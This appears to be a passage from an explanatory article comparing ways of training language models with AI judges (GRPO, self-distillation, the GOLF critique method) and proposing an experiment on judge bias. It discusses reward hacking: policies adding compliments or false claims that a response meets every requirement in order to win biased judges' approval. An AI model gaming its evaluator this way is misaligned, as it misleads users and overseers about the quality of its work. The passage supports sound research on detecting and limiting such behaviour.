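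A better judge removed some of self-distillation's advantage. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, GRPO matched self-distillation in medicine and beat it in science, 39.2 to 35.9. GRPO's answers were still longer, at about 1,200 tokens by the end of training, compared with 700 in medicine and 900 in science for self-distillation. The claim check did not include this GRPO model.

A rubric in the prompt can also add unwanted text to a model's reasoning. When the Qwen3 models answered medical questions with a rubric, their written reasoning referred to the criteria in 70% to 73% of answers, sometimes by number, although they were told not to. A policy that imitated this reasoning would refer to criteria it had never received. The team therefore trained the policy only on the final answers, which raised its scores by 2 to 4 points.

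### Written feedback alongside a verdict

GOLF, the main method in Huang and colleagues' paper, keeps the judge's verdict and adds written feedback. For open-ended requests, a judge decides whether each of the policy's eight answers is better than a reference answer from GPT-4o, and writes a critique of each of the eight. The policy then receives its failed answers together with the critiques and writes improved versions. If all eight original answers failed, a successful improved version replaces one of them before the update.

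The replacement adds a successful response to a group from which the policy would otherwise have learned nothing. In one example, a user asked for ten reasons why AI should not replace humans. The critiques pointed out overlapping reasons, an unexplained phrase and a missing discussion of job losses, and the improved list fixed all three problems.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, GOLF reached a length-controlled win rate of 69.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.2% for the same kind of verdict without written feedback. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3-8B, at 71.9% versus 68.3%. Correcting for length makes this better evidence than a raw win rate, but GPT-4o was again the grader.

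Both the critiques and the other failed answers helped. For Llama, the average over four benchmarks was 48.8 with both, 42.9 when the policy revised a single answer using its critique, and 39.6 when it had several failed answers but no critiques. Ordinary training still scored lower with twice as many answers.

But an improved answer enters training only if the judge approves it. If the judge favors answers with compliments, a revision that adds one is more likely to become a positive training example. Huang and colleagues warn that training may reinforce biases in judges or critiques. Their revision prompt also forbids notes such as a claim that the response meets all requirements, which resembles the false claims that Wang and colleagues found.

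### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test whether advice limits reward hacking by giving a feedback model a known bias and measuring how far it spreads to the policies trained on its feedback. For example, they could instruct the model to favor answers that open with a compliment, then use it to train copies of the same policy on whole-number ratings, probability-weighted ratings and advice. Another set of copies would learn from the same model without that instruction. All the policies would need the same number of answers and enough training for those learning from ratings to pass their peak.

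A program could count words, compliments and stock closing lines at every checkpoint. People who know the subject would check the claims in the answers and compare the answers without knowing how the policies were trained. They should also compare answers of similar length, so that extra text does not determine the result.

If the problem comes from reducing an assessment to a single number, compliments should spread less with advice than with either kind of rating, for the same improvement in substance. If probability-weighted ratings do as well as advice, most of the problem comes from the whole-number scale. If compliments spread just as much with advice as with ratings, advice passes on the evaluator's bias.

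The researchers should then repeat the test with a bias that nobody planted, such as the preference for agreeable answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in three leading judges. A planted instruction to value compliments could easily reappear in the coach's advice, but a preference the coach never states might not.
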